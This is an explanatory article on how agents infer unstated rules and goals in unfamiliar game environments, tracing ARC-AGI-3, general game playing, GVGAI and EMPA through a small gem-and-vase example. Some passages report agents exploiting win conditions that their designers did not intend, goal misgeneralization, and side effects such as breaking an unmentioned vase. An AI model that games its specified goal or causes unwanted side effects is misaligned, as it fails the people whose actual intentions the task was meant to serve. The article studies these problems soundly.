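# Evaluating how agents infer unstated goals in unfamiliar interactive environments

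## Hidden rules, hidden goals and the terms needed to test for them

Some tests put an AI system into an unfamiliar environment, usually a game, without telling it the rules or the goal. The system has to work out both by acting and watching what happens. This ability matters outside games because people who give an AI system a task rarely specify everything that would count as doing it well.

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that players get no objective or instructions, yet at least two of the ten untrained people who tried each game finished it the first time they encountered it. Leading models scored below 1% when the games came out in March 2026. Six months later, *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 99.2% on the 25 public games, which are easier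 than the ones the Foundation withholds. The model in that study worked inside a harness, the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and submits its actions. Programs had less to infer in older contests. The general game playing competitions that began in 2005 gave each program the full rules, including the winning condition.

A score of 99.2% means that an agent won in few moves. The score doesn't show what the agent broke along the way or whether it understood what counted as winning. Testing for these requires some terms, which are easier to learn from a game small enough to remember in full.

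### A gem, an exit and a vase

```
#  .  .  .  #
P  G  V  .  X
```

P marks the player's starting cell, G a gem, V a vase, X an exit and # a wall; the dots are bare floor. The player moves up, down, left or right, one cell at a time. Stepping onto the gem picks it up, and stepping onto the vase permanently breaks it. The level ends in a win when the player reaches the exit carrying the gem.

Going straight along the bottom row takes four moves and breaks the vase, while the detour through the top row (right, up, right, right, down, right) takes six and leaves it whole. The names "gem", "vase" and "exit" are the designer's, and a player without instructions sees coloured squares and has four buttons.

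The player is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. The agent chooses an *action*, and the environment returns an *observation*, here a new picture of the grid. The *state* is the full condition of the environment at one moment, and the *rules* (also called the dynamics) determine how the state changes in response to actions. A *reward* is a number the environment assigns to what happens. An agent's *policy* specifies an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state. An *episode* is one run from the starting position to an end.

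Researchers usually describe all this as a *Markov decision process*, written (S, A, T, R, s0). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

- S is the set of states. In the gem game a state consists of where the player stands (eight open cells), whether it holds the gem, and whether the vase is whole. That makes 32 combinations, but play can reach only 16 of them, mostly because the player cannot leave its first cell without picking up the gem.
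- A is the set of actions, here the four moves.
- T is the transition function, which is to say the rules. T(s, a) = s′ means that action a in state s leads to state s′. From the start, "right" leads to the state in which the player stands on the gem's cell, holds the gem, and the vase is whole.
- R is the reward. For a game that one either wins or does not, R(s) = 1 if s is a winning state and 0 otherwise.
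- s0 is the starting state.

In worlds with chance, T gives probabilities over next states, and R can be any number. The simple version is enough for most of what follows. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses it for each level of ARC-AGI-3, with a whole 64-by-64 grid as the state and a yes-or-no R for "level complete". If the grid left something out, such as whether the player holds the gem, the process would be *partially observable*, and the agent would have to decide what to do based on its history of observations and actions instead of the state.

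### Three ways of being in the dark

The phrase "doesn't know the game" can mean that an agent does not know the rules, that nobody has told it the goal, or that it never sees the reward. Any of these conditions can hold without the others.

An agent may know exactly what its user wants but not know the rules of its environment. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (2026) studies a case in which the agent receives an instruction at the start but has to infer the rules by interacting, because its observations do not reveal them. In the gem game, a player who has been told to "carry the gem to the exit" must still learn which button moves it right and what happens when it walks into the vase. This problem differs from partial observability, because a player can see every detail of the present state and still not know what a button will do.

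When a goal is unstated, the agent is missing information about R rather than T. Zeng and colleagues define the two unknowns separately, as a transition function T and a completion predicate G, with G(s) = 1 when the task is done. The agent has to discover both. It can still receive some information about an unstated goal. In *Twin*, the agent receives the next grid and a signal when it completes a level. The official prompt for ARC-AGI-3 includes the sentence "Your goal is to win", so the model knows that it has to win but not what winning consists of.

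Designers can also give the agent feedback on its partial progress toward a hidden goal. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 text worlds in which the agent is not told the goal but sees a row of five marks fill up as it gets closer. In principle, marking these intermediate successes makes the goal much easier to find.

Liu's worlds were still hard without prior knowledge. The model that Liu used to check them reached the goal in 0.6% of its attempts without a note, and in 95.8% when it had a note of at most 300 characters on how the world works. The model could therefore play these worlds well once it had that knowledge. However, a large gap was guaranteed, because Liu admitted a world only if this same model mostly succeeded with the note and mostly failed without it. The note also covers both the rules and the goal, so the experiment cannot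 show how much of the failure came from not knowing the goal. Of the 323 facts that make up the 56 worlds, 65 concern the goal and the rest concern mechanisms, dangers, quantities and the order of steps.

The goal may be harder to infer than the rules. As Skoutnev and colleagues point out, every action yields evidence about T, because the agent sees what the action did. The agent gets positive evidence about R only when a level ends in a win. Until then, it gets only negative evidence. If play continues after the agent reaches a state, it can rule out any guess under which that state would have won.

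In the last condition, a reward exists and defines the task, but the agent does not see it. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The task has not changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, but the agent stops receiving them. Formally, they add a *monitor* between the environment and the agent, which at each step either passes on the true reward or returns the symbol ⊥, for "unobserved".

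Unobserved reward differs from *sparse* reward, which is nearly always zero but still informative because the agent sees each zero. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) illustrates the difference with a corridor that has a rewarding cell at its right-hand end and a button that lets the agent see its rewards but carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk right without pressing the button, because the agent earns the reward whether or not it sees it. But to learn that the right-hand end is worth reaching, the agent may first have to press the button and accept the penalty.

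If an agent can never observe some reward, no amount of practice guarantees that it will find the best policy. Kazemipour and colleagues use a cautious substitute, in which the agent assumes the worst possible value for any reward it has tried hard enough to observe without success. In their illustration, one path leads to gold and another to something the agent can never observe, either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. Their agent takes the gold and cannot find out whether it gave up the treasure.

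In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) let an agent explore an environment with no reward, then gave it a reward function and had it plan from what it had already seen, without further interaction. They proved that the agent needs more episodes when its exploration has to serve any reward that might come later. The number of episodes then grows with the square of the number of states, rather than in proportion to it, as it does when the reward is fixed in advance.

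Instruction-free games like ARC-AGI-3 hide the rules and leave the goal unstated, but they show the agent when it has won, so they hide less than they seem to. An agent that breaks a vase while doing a task may get no comparable signal that it has done something unwanted.

### What the designer coded and what somebody wanted

The *win condition* is the test the designer builds into the game to decide whether a level has been won. In the gem game, it checks for the gem and the exit but not the vase, so the four-move route, which breaks the vase, and the six-move route both win. A benchmark that counts moves, as ARC-AGI-3 does, scores the four-move route higher.

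Now suppose the room belongs to someone who wanted the gem brought out and would have been upset about the vase, but never thought to mention the vase. The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot knocks over a vase of water because it stands on the quickest path for moving a box. The paper argues that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. Adding a penalty for breaking the vase helps little, because the robot could break too many other things. Such damage is a *side effect*, a change that the agent causes but its goal did not require.

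In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) described the gap using two functions: a reward R, which the agent sees, and a hidden function R\*, which represents what the designer actually wants. One of their grids closely resembles the gem game. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses one point per step, but a box stands in the way. The short path pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A longer path pushes it somewhere it can be moved back from. R does not account for the box's position, while R\* subtracts 10 points if the box is in a corner and 5 if it is against a wall.

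Leike and colleagues grant that it seems unfair to penalize an agent using criteria it cannot see. But they argue that such situations are likely to arise in the real world when safety is at stake, and that an agent could in principle have some general method for avoiding the damage. Amodei and colleagues had earlier given a reason to hope for such a method. Side effects are similar across tasks, so knocking over furniture, for example, is bad whether the job is cleaning or painting.

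This reply is weaker in a game without instructions. An agent that knows its job is to fetch a gem can reasonably guess that the vase is somebody's property. An agent that does not know its job has to consider that the job might be to smash vases. If it treats every breakable thing as precious, it cannot find out what wins. Assuming the worst about unseen rewards does not settle the question either, because the agent has not seen the owner's opinion of people breaking the vase or of people walking on the floor. It needs some prior sense, from outside the game, of what people tend to mind.

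A win condition can also fail to capture what its designer intended. An agent might find a two-move exploit in a level that takes people twenty moves, so the ARC Prize Foundation caps the credit for such exploits. The agent would have met the coded condition but probably not played the game the designer had in mind.

### Two goals that fit the same level

Suppose the goal of a game is to bring the gem to the exit, and an agent wins the first level by taking the straight route. Everything it saw also fits the goal "reach the exit", so the win doesn't show which goal is correct.

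More play on the same level will not help distinguish the two goals. The player is at the exit in only two of the 16 reachable states, one with the vase whole and one with it broken, and is carrying the gem in both. The goals agree on every reachable state, so an agent pursuing either one plays identically and gets the same score.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level like this *non-distinguishing*, because every policy that is optimal for a *proxy* goal is also optimal for the true goal it resembles. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy is not optimal for the true goal. Moving the gem into a side room would make the gem game's level distinguishing. An agent that believes the goal is to reach the exit would then walk straight there without the gem, and nothing would happen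 when it arrived.

Agents that learn from reward over many episodes have made a similar mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a maze with keys and chests, where the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, and the agent learned to collect keys and visit a chest now and then. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. In both this case and the gem game, the early score was good, so it did not reveal the error. The maze agent's wrong goal came from training, however, whereas the player of the gem game forms a wrong guess within a single sitting and can still revise it.

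A four-move win is also consistent with the goal "break the vase, then reach the exit." The agent *can* test this goal on the first level by replaying it and taking the detour, but only after it has broken a vase.

### Acting to learn and acting to win

An agent in a new environment has to divide its moves between *exploration*, acting to learn something, and *exploitation*, acting on what it already knows to gain reward. An agent that only exploits may settle for the first thing that works, while one that only explores never finishes. Zeng and colleagues note that a single move often both advances the task and supplies evidence about how the environment works. ARC-AGI-3 counts every action up to the win, without separating exploration from exploitation.

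A newcomer who steps onto the strange square to see what it does is exploring, and breaks the vase out of ignorance. A player who has seen a vase break before and takes the short route anyway is exploiting. The vase breaks in both cases, but a more careful way of finding out could have prevented only the first. Amodei and colleagues call that problem *safe exploration*, and give the example of a cleaning robot that may experiment with mopping strategies but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The problem is often easy to miss in games, because a reset restores the vase, and some ARC-AGI-3 games also have an undo button.

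For any test in which an agent must work out what to do on its own, and for any resulting score, we should ask whether the agent inferred the right goal or only one that happened to fit the levels it played. We should also ask what it damaged while finding out.

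## What game-playing competitions told the agent and what they left it to find

Researchers tested programs on unfamiliar games long before ARC-AGI-3, but the early contests supplied nearly everything that ARC-AGI-3 withholds. Over about thirty years, some organisers stopped giving programs the rules, and some also stopped giving them a simulator. None of the contests in this section withheld both the stated goal and the score. An agent can only show that it worked something out if nobody told it, so it helps to know what each contest disclosed before considering who won.

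### Programs that read the rulebook

By the early 1990s, programs played chess very well, but their programmers had done most of the thinking about chess. Pell (1992), in *METAGAME*, illustrated this with a thought experiment. A researcher will soon receive the rules of some game and has a fixed time to write a program that will play it against strong opponents. The researcher is paid according to how many games the program wins. If the game is chess, the researcher can borrow the best chess program. If the game is new, the researcher can borrow a fast search method, but the search needs an *evaluation function*, a formula that estimates how good an unfinished position is. Somebody who understands the game has to write that formula, so a win is poor evidence that the program analysed anything.

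Pell proposed that programmers finish their work before they know the games. A publicly available program would generate new games within an agreed class, and each entrant would take the rules as input and play the other entrants. Pell preferred a generator to human designers because entrants would otherwise have to guess what a creative designer might come up with. Pell suggested 24 hours of analysis before the competition, 20 minutes of play per game and 3 minutes between games.

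*Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (Pell, 1993) then described Metagamer, a program that played a class of symmetric games that includes chess, checkers and shogi. Metagamer estimated how much each kind of piece was worth by analysing the rules of each game, not by learning from experience. Its estimates resembled those experts use for known games. The program therefore inferred what was valuable, but from a winning condition it already had.

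In 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sponsored an open competition in *general game playing*, with a $10,000 prize. The competition became annual, and Genesereth and Björnsson (2013) report in *The International General Game Playing Competition* that it usually drew 10 to 15 entries. The organisers at Stanford University composed and selected the games, which were often variants of familiar ones, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or nine simultaneous games of noughts and crosses. Each program received the rules only when a match began. AAAI (2010) opened the contest to everyone except affiliates of Stanford.

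### The Game Description Language

The organisers wrote the rules in the *Game Description Language* (GDL), a form of logic. A GDL description treats a state of the game as a list of facts, such as "the centre square contains a nought", and uses a fixed vocabulary to define how play proceeds:

- `role(r)`: r is one of the players.
- `init(p)`: fact p holds at the start.
- `true(p)`: fact p holds now.
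- `does(r, a)`: player r takes action a on this step.
- `legal(r, a)`: player r may take action a now.
- `next(p)`: fact p will hold in the next state.
- `terminal`: the game is over.
- `goal(r, v)`: if the game ended now, player r would receive the value v, from 0 to 100.

In noughts and crosses, a player gets 100 for completing a line, 50 for a draw and 0 if the opponent completes a line.

The gem game from the previous section fits in a few lines. The cells of the bottom row are b1 to b5, with the gem on b2, the vase on b3 and the exit at b5. `<=` means "if", `&` means "and" and `~` means "not". Capital letters are variables, and the text after each `%` is a comment.

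```
role(player)                     % there is one player

init(at(b1))                     % it starts at the left of the bottom row
init(whole(vase))                % the vase starts unbroken

step(b1, right, b2)              % going right from b1 leads to b2
                                 % (17 more such facts complete the map)

legal(player, D) <=              % a move is legal if it leads to a cell
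    true(at(C)) & step(C, D, E)

enters(E) <=                     % E is the cell the player steps into
    does(player, D) & true(at(C)) & step(C, D, E)

next(at(E)) <= enters(E)
next(holding(gem)) <= enters(b2)            % stepping on the gem takes it
next(holding(gem)) <= true(holding(gem))    % the player then keeps it
next(whole(vase)) <=                        % the vase stays whole
    true(whole(vase)) & ~enters(b3)         % unless the player steps on it

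won <= true(at(b5)) & true(holding(gem))
terminal <= won
goal(player, 100) <= won
goal(player, 0) <= ~won
```

A program with this description can work out, before making a single move, that going right four times wins. It can also work out that those four moves break the vase and that the vase has no effect on the result. If the designer minded about the vase, two lines would be enough to say so:

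```
goal(player, 100) <= won & true(whole(vase))
goal(player, 50)  <= won & ~true(whole(vase))
```

Every competent entrant would then take the detour. Under the first description, an entrant that broke the vase would still have understood the game, and whoever wrote the goal would be at fault.

A program called the game manager ran each match. It sent every player a start message containing the player's role, the GDL description and two time limits. The *start clock* set how long the player had to study the rules before play began, and the *play clock* set how long it had for each move. A sample match allowed 90 seconds for study and 30 seconds per move. If a player missed the deadline for a move, the manager chose an arbitrary legal move for it.

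Because each program had the full `goal` relation, these contests could not test goal inference. An entrant could lose by searching too slowly or misjudging a position, but it never had to work out what counted as winning. The contests tested planning and the logical reasoning needed to turn a rulebook into a search.

### What won when the goal was known

Most games are too large for a program to search to the end, so the first entrants had to build evaluation functions without human help. They started from general rules of thumb, such as *mobility* (the number of legal moves a player has) and how closely a position resembled a winning one. Cluneplayer, the 2005 winner, used the start clock to play practice games against itself and weighted each rule of thumb by how well it seemed to work in the game at hand.

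This method could go badly wrong. As Genesereth and Björnsson recount, Cluneplayer reached the final again in 2006 and rated restricting its opponent's moves as very important. The game was a variant of checkers with forced moves, and the best way Cluneplayer found to restrict its opponent was to sacrifice its own pieces, usually without being able to recapture. It lost to a program called Fluxplayer. Cluneplayer had the correct goal throughout, but someone who saw only its moves could easily have concluded otherwise. Poor play, like good play on an easy level, is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent has the right goal.

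The largest improvement came from *Monte Carlo tree search*, which CadiaPlayer used to win in 2007, 2008 and 2012. The program picks a legal move, simulates the rest of the game with partly random moves, and looks up the goal value of the final state. It repeats this many times, averages the results for each move, and runs more simulations of moves that have done well. It needs no formula for unfinished positions, because every simulation runs until the rules assign a value. By 2013 almost every general game player used some version of the method, and the competition had added a demonstration match between the winning program and a person. The person won the first match and the programs won all the later ones.

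Monte Carlo tree search needs a game's rules to run simulations and its goal to score them. A program given the rules of the gem game but not its goal could simulate thousands of walks around the room, but it would have no scores to average.

A later version of the language, *GDL-II*, hid part of the state. In Battleship, a player does not know where the enemy's ships are, and in a card game it does not know the other players' hands or the next card. A GDL-II player has to consider which states are compatible with what it has seen, but it still receives the rules and the goal. A forum post by alandau (2013) lists two competitions with a GDL-II track. Fluxii won the first, in Germany in 2011, and CadiaPlayer won the second, which researchers from the University of New South Wales organised at a 2012 conference. Genesereth and Björnsson still called the players for such games rudimentary.

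### A simulator in place of the rules

The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), which began in 2014, did not give agents the rules of the games they played. The games were simple two-dimensional arcade games and puzzles, and the final ranking used ten that the entrants had never seen. The organisers had seen game-specific engineering build up in single-game contests, such as simulated car racing, and wanted to make it impossible.

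Designers wrote the games in the *Video Game Description Language* (VGDL). *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the language in four parts. The Sprite Set lists the kinds of object and how they behave. The Interaction Set specifies what happens when two objects collide, including any change in the score. The Termination Set determines when the game ends, and the Mapping Set links each object to a text character, so that a designer can draw a level as a block of text. In a VGDL version of the gem game, the rule for breaking the vase would be in the Interaction Set and the win condition would be in the Termination Set.

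The agents did not see these files. Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues (2016) report in *General Video Game AI* that the organisers never told agents the rules, how the objects behaved or what was required to win. At each step the agent received the score, whether the game was over and who had won, the available actions, its own character's position and possessions, a history of collisions, and the position and type number of every other object.

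This still helped the agent a good deal. The framework sorted objects into categories such as resources, which the player can collect, and portals, which include entrances and exits. In the gem game, an agent would not have seen the words "gem" and "exit", but it could have learned that one object was collectable and another was possibly a way out. One of the framework's sample agents had such a guess built in. It looked one step ahead and preferred moves that raised the score or brought it closer to portals and other characters.

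Agents in the planning track also received a *forward model*, a simulator of the actual game. An agent could copy the current state, try an action in the copy and see the result, as many times as its time limit allowed. It had one second to prepare and 40 milliseconds for each move. If it took between 40 and 50 milliseconds, its character did nothing on that step, and if it took longer than 50, the organisers disqualified it.

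A forward model provides much of the information in the missing rulebook. In the gem game there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to choose four moves, and only one of them, four moves to the right, wins. An agent with a forward model can simulate all 256 and look for the one that ends with the status "player wins", without needing a hypothesis about gems or exits. Although the win condition is unstated, the agent can check whether any state it can reach in simulation meets it, which takes only time. The agent can also break the vase in simulation without touching the real one, but this only shows that the vase breaks, not whether anybody minds.

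This kind of search works when a win is close enough to find. Otherwise, the agent has to rely on the score or on some reason to explore. The 2018 survey by Perez-Liebana and colleagues describes several attempts to provide such a reason. One agent recorded which kinds of object had helped or harmed it and steered its simulations toward kinds it had not yet met. Another version of Monte Carlo tree search aimed both to raise the score and to explore more of the level. It won 42.38% of its games, compared with 32.24% for the ordinary version, which suggests that the score was an incomplete guide to winning.

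Across the first two editions, the winning agents won about half of their games on average. When one researcher gave Monte Carlo tree search up to 30 times its usual time budget, its results improved only slightly, through fewer losses rather than more wins. The survey attributes the remaining difficulty partly to how different the games were. The most successful entrant, YOLOBOT, handled this variety by searching systematically for a solution when a game seemed to involve no chance and using Monte Carlo tree search otherwise.

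The two-player planning track, which started in 2016, included both competitive and cooperative games, and the organisers never told the agents which kind they were playing. An agent therefore had to act without knowing whether its own success helped or hurt the other player. Few entrants tried to find out. Most assumed that the other player would move at random, and one assumed that it would always cooperate.

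### Playing without a simulator

The learning track, which ran from 2017, removed the forward model. An agent had to take real actions in the game to find out what they did, as a person would. It could still see its score and whether it had won or lost.

In the first edition, each agent had five minutes to practise on three levels of a game and then played two new levels ten times each. The winner used *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Its reward was the change in score from one step to the next. The entrant had therefore set raising the score as the goal in advance, so the agent did not have to infer what winning required.

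A modified version of YOLOBOT also entered and did poorly. Its developers blamed the collision model they had to write to replace the missing simulator. Two other researchers later built an agent that learned an approximate forward model by playing under the 2017 rules. It beat the best 2017 entry but did much worse than the best agents that had the real simulator.

In 2018 the organisers relaxed the conditions. They used only three games, published them in advance with two levels of each, and kept three more levels of each secret. Entrants could train for as long as they liked. From then on, developers could learn the rules and the goal, although the agent was given neither. Only one group entered, with two agents. On the nine secret levels, the better one scored higher than an agent that moved at random on two, lower on four and the same on three. OLETS, the tree-search agent that had won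 the first planning competition, played the same levels with the forward model and outscored both on seven of them.

*Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports the editions that followed. "Random" in this table is the organisers' baseline, which picks each action with equal probability.

| Edition | Agent | Ranking points | Wins out of 180 |
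|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, first contest | mballa | 174 | 10 |
| | Random | 158 | 1 |
| | Ben | 151 | 14 |
| 2019, second contest | Random | 158 | 9 |
| | mballa | 153 | 20 |
| | TNTBot | 124 | 1 |
| | UjiAgent | 120 | 0 |
| 2020 | Xybb | 189 | 10 |
| | Random | 149 | 4 |
| | Visionpack2 (best of the other four) | 129 | 2 |

The random agent took first place in the second contest of 2019, although mballa won more than twice as many games. In the first contest, the agent with the most wins came last. Both results follow from the ranking rule, which sorted the agents on each level by average score and used wins only to break ties. An agent that collected points without finishing a level could outrank one that finished it, so the ranking alone was misleading about which agent was better at winning.

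Still, none of these agents won often. Even mballa's 20 wins in the second contest were a win rate of only 11%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the test levels differed too much from the training levels, sometimes even in size, which made some agents fail outright because they expected a fixed screen size. For 2020 the organisers kept the size constant and made the test levels by altering or combining the training levels. Only Xybb, which used Hu and colleagues' own method, beat the random agent that year, and it won 10 of 180 games.

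Nobody entered in 2021, so the organisers compared a baseline called Arcane, which was another version of the same method, with agents that had a forward model. On the game TrappedHero, Arcane won all 20 runs on one of its two training levels and none on the other four. OLETS, one of the agents with a forward model, won between 9 and 16 of its 20 runs on every level, or 66 out of 100 in total. The random agent won none.

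The forward model showed agents both what an action would do and whether the result would be a win. When the organisers removed it, agents lost their knowledge of the dynamics and a way to check for a win before acting. Comparing the tracks therefore can't show how much each loss contributed to the gap between OLETS and the learning agents. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need either an agent whose forward model predicts the next state but not the score or result, or an agent with a written goal and no forward model, and the GVGAI tracks included neither.

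### How much the score gave away

Many GVGAI games award points for progress, and the points can reveal much of the win condition. One of the 2020 games, WaterPuzzle, is nearly the same as the gem game. The agent wins by collecting a key in a maze and then touching a door. It earns a reward for picking up the key and another for reaching the door with it, so an agent that sees the score rise at the key has learned half of the win condition. In the gem game, a similar reward for picking up the gem would be a strong hint that the gem matters, but it would not settle whether the exit does.

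Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, tested how well an agent without a simulator can learn to play from the score. They trained three well-known algorithms, which use neural networks to learn from reward, on eight GVGAI games, giving each algorithm a million steps per game. The algorithms improved on most of the games. The 2018 survey compares these results with those of planning agents, and on six of the eight games none of the three algorithms did better than the planners. On Seaquest, a game with a large element of chance, one of them scored almost twice as much as the best planner.

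The algorithms did badly when a game gave no points during play and only reported a win or a loss at the end. ARC-AGI-3 is similar, since its only signal is that a level is complete. An agent that learns by adjusting its behaviour toward higher scores has nothing to adjust toward until it wins by accident. If it never wins, a million steps of practice may teach it very little about the goal.

A person might do better on such games by using knowledge from outside them. In Wait for Breakfast, one of the eight games, a waiter brings food to the only table with a single chair. The player wins by sitting there after the food arrives and eating it. Anyone who has been to a café can guess this from the picture. An agent that sees numbered objects, or learns from pixels without having seen a café, has to discover it by trial and error. A score can also mislead, and researchers have built "deceptive"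 games in which following the points leads an agent away from the win.

The GVGAI games remained in use after the contests ended. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) uses the games and agents of the single-player planning track to study how to find the best agent for each game when there are too many combinations to test thoroughly. Random behavior by items or enemies in many of the games makes this harder, because the same agent can get very different scores between runs. A win rate from ten or twenty runs is therefore only a rough estimate, which matters for the learning track, where the numbers of wins are small.

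### Competitions built around reward

Reinforcement learning researchers held their own contests before GVGAI existed. In these contests, the agent receives observations and a reward and must learn from them how to act. The aim is always to collect as much reward as possible, so within the contest the agent needs no further description of the goal.

The organisers wanted to find agents that could learn more than one task. A 2006 NeurIPS workshop, which concluded the first annual Reinforcement Learning Competition, announced a pentathlon to be won by the agent that performed best across five domains. The programme of ICML's *Second Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* (2008) lists a similar event, the *Polyathlon*, alongside five single problems that included Tetris and helicopter control. Whiteson, Tanner and White (2010) explain in *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition*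 that the organisers had redesigned the evaluation to encourage robust learning methods.

Like Metagame, these competitions required breadth, but their agents learned by acting. The competitions still could not show whether an agent had inferred a goal. In the gem game, an agent heading only for the exit would collect the same reward as one that knew it needed the gem.

In 2013 Genesereth and Björnsson described two possible kinds of contest in which players would have less information. In *inductive* general game playing, players would see examples of play and have to work out the rules themselves. In "really general game playing", which the two researchers did not expect anyone to work on soon, a player would know only its sensors, its possible actions and the reading of a "utility meter" that showed how well it was doing. Players in ARC-AGI-3 have even less information in one respect,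 because they get no running measure of progress within a level.

The table below summarises what the agent itself received in each contest. Developers sometimes knew more, as in the GVGAI learning track from 2018.

| Contest | Rules given? | Simulator given? | Score visible? | Win condition stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metagame (proposed 1992) | Yes | No, but the agent can build one from the rules | The agent can work out results from the rules | Yes |
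| International General Game Playing Competition (from 2005) | Yes, in GDL | No, but the agent can build one from the rules | The agent can work out goal values from the rules | Yes |
| Contests using GDL-II (2011 and 2012) | Yes, but part of the state is hidden | No, but the agent can simulate states it considers possible | The agent can work out goal values for those states | Yes |
| GVGAI planning track (from 2014) | No | Yes | Yes | No, but simulated states show wins and losses |
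| GVGAI learning track (from 2017) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement Learning Competitions (2006 and 2008) | No | No | Yes, as reward | No, beyond the aim of collecting reward |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | No | No | No, only a signal when a level is complete | No |

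## Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting

An agent that receives neither a rulebook nor a simulator has to learn the rules itself. Researchers call its learned account of the rules a *world model*, which the agent uses to predict what an action will do and to plan. With a good enough world model, an agent can search ahead much as the GVGAI planners did with the simulator the organisers supplied.

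The agent builds the model in a loop. It takes an action and records the *transition*, which is the state before, the action and the state after. If the model predicted a different result, the agent revises the model. Then the agent chooses its next action, ideally one whose result it cannot yet predict. In the gem game, a newcomer who presses "right" sees the player move one cell and a coloured square disappear. Resetting and pressing "right" again would teach the newcomer very little, while stepping onto the next coloured square would show what that square does.

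### Recovering rules from recorded play

Researchers can study the revising step without the acting. Cropper, Evans and Law (2019), in *Inductive general game playing*, took up Genesereth and Björnsson's proposal that programs should work out a game's rules from examples of play. They recorded 1,000 episodes of each of 50 games from the general game playing competition, with every player moving at random. A learning program then had to recover each game's GDL rules for `legal`, `next`, `goal` and `terminal`, which made 200 tasks.

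To learn `next`, the program receives each move and the facts that held before it. The facts that held afterwards are positive examples, and every other possible fact is a negative example. When the player in the gem game first steps right, `next(at(b2))`, `next(holding(gem))` and `next(whole(vase))` are positive and `next(at(b1))` is negative. The program searches for rules that imply all the positive examples in the recordings and none of the negative ones.

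Cropper and colleagues gave four logic-learning programs 30 minutes per task. The best of them, ILASP, learned perfectly accurate rules for 40% of the tasks. It did worst on `next`, the rules for how the state changes, with perfect accuracy in only 18% of the games. Most failures were timeouts, because the rules were too long for the search. Describing a win in Connect Four takes 72 conditions, even with helper concepts such as "row" and "diagonal", which the programs were not given.

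They required perfect accuracy because small errors compound when an agent plans. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts a 50-step plan correctly only about 61% of the time. Less strict measures can also be very misleading. One of their baselines predicted that nothing would ever change, so it never predicted the consequence of a move. On the board game Breakthrough, where a turn moves one piece, it still scored 96% on a measure that averages accuracy on true facts and accuracy on false ones, while ILASP scored 97%.

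Random play also leaves gaps in the training recordings. In those of a game called Untwisty Corridor, no episode reached an ending, so ILASP learned a rule that the game never ends, which was consistent with all the recordings.

The learner in this set-up never acts, so it cannot visit the states it is missing. It does get far more help with the goal than a player of ARC-AGI-3, because the recordings label every state with its `goal` value. These labels would still not be enough in the gem game, because ILASP prefers short rules, and "the player is at the exit" is shorter than "the player is at the exit and holds the gem". Both rules fit every state that play can reach, so the shorter, wrong one would count as a perfect solution.

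### Exploring to settle a theory

People seem to explore more deliberately than this. When they meet a new game, they assume it contains objects of different kinds, that things happen when objects touch, and that some outcome counts as winning. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes the "Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent" (EMPA), which has those assumptions built in.

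EMPA's hypotheses are game descriptions in VGDL, the language of the GVGAI games. Each hypothesis θ specifies how every kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds collide, and what ends the game in a win or a loss. With only ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA compares them using Bayes' rule:

```
p(θ | states, actions)  ∝  p(states | θ, actions) × p(θ)
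```

The left-hand side is the probability of a description given what the agent has seen. The first factor on the right measures how well the description predicts those observations. The second factor is the description's probability before play, which EMPA sets equal for all descriptions.

In these games nearly all changes come from contact between objects, so the most informative event is a collision between two kinds of object that the agent has not yet seen touch. EMPA makes explicit plans to cause such collisions, sometimes long ones that have no other purpose. Meanwhile, it uses the most probable description of the game as a simulator to plan towards winning, and rewards itself for reaching subgoals.

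Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each game. They told participants which keys they could press, that each game had several levels, and that they should try to figure out how it worked. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, with colours shuffled between participants, so nobody could guess an object's role from its appearance. The researchers measured efficiency as the fraction of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than people on about two thirds. Double DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games.

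Much of EMPA's success came from its exploration rule. When the researchers replaced the rule with occasional random moves, EMPA failed badly on games where a player must do several things in sequence before discovering how to win.

EMPA had a large advantage, though, because its designers gave it a symbolic list of objects and their positions, and a hypothesis language that matched the one the games were written in. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that fit the agent's hypotheses less closely. EMPA also considers only win conditions of the form "no objects of this kind remain", so inferring the goal only requires choosing a kind of object.

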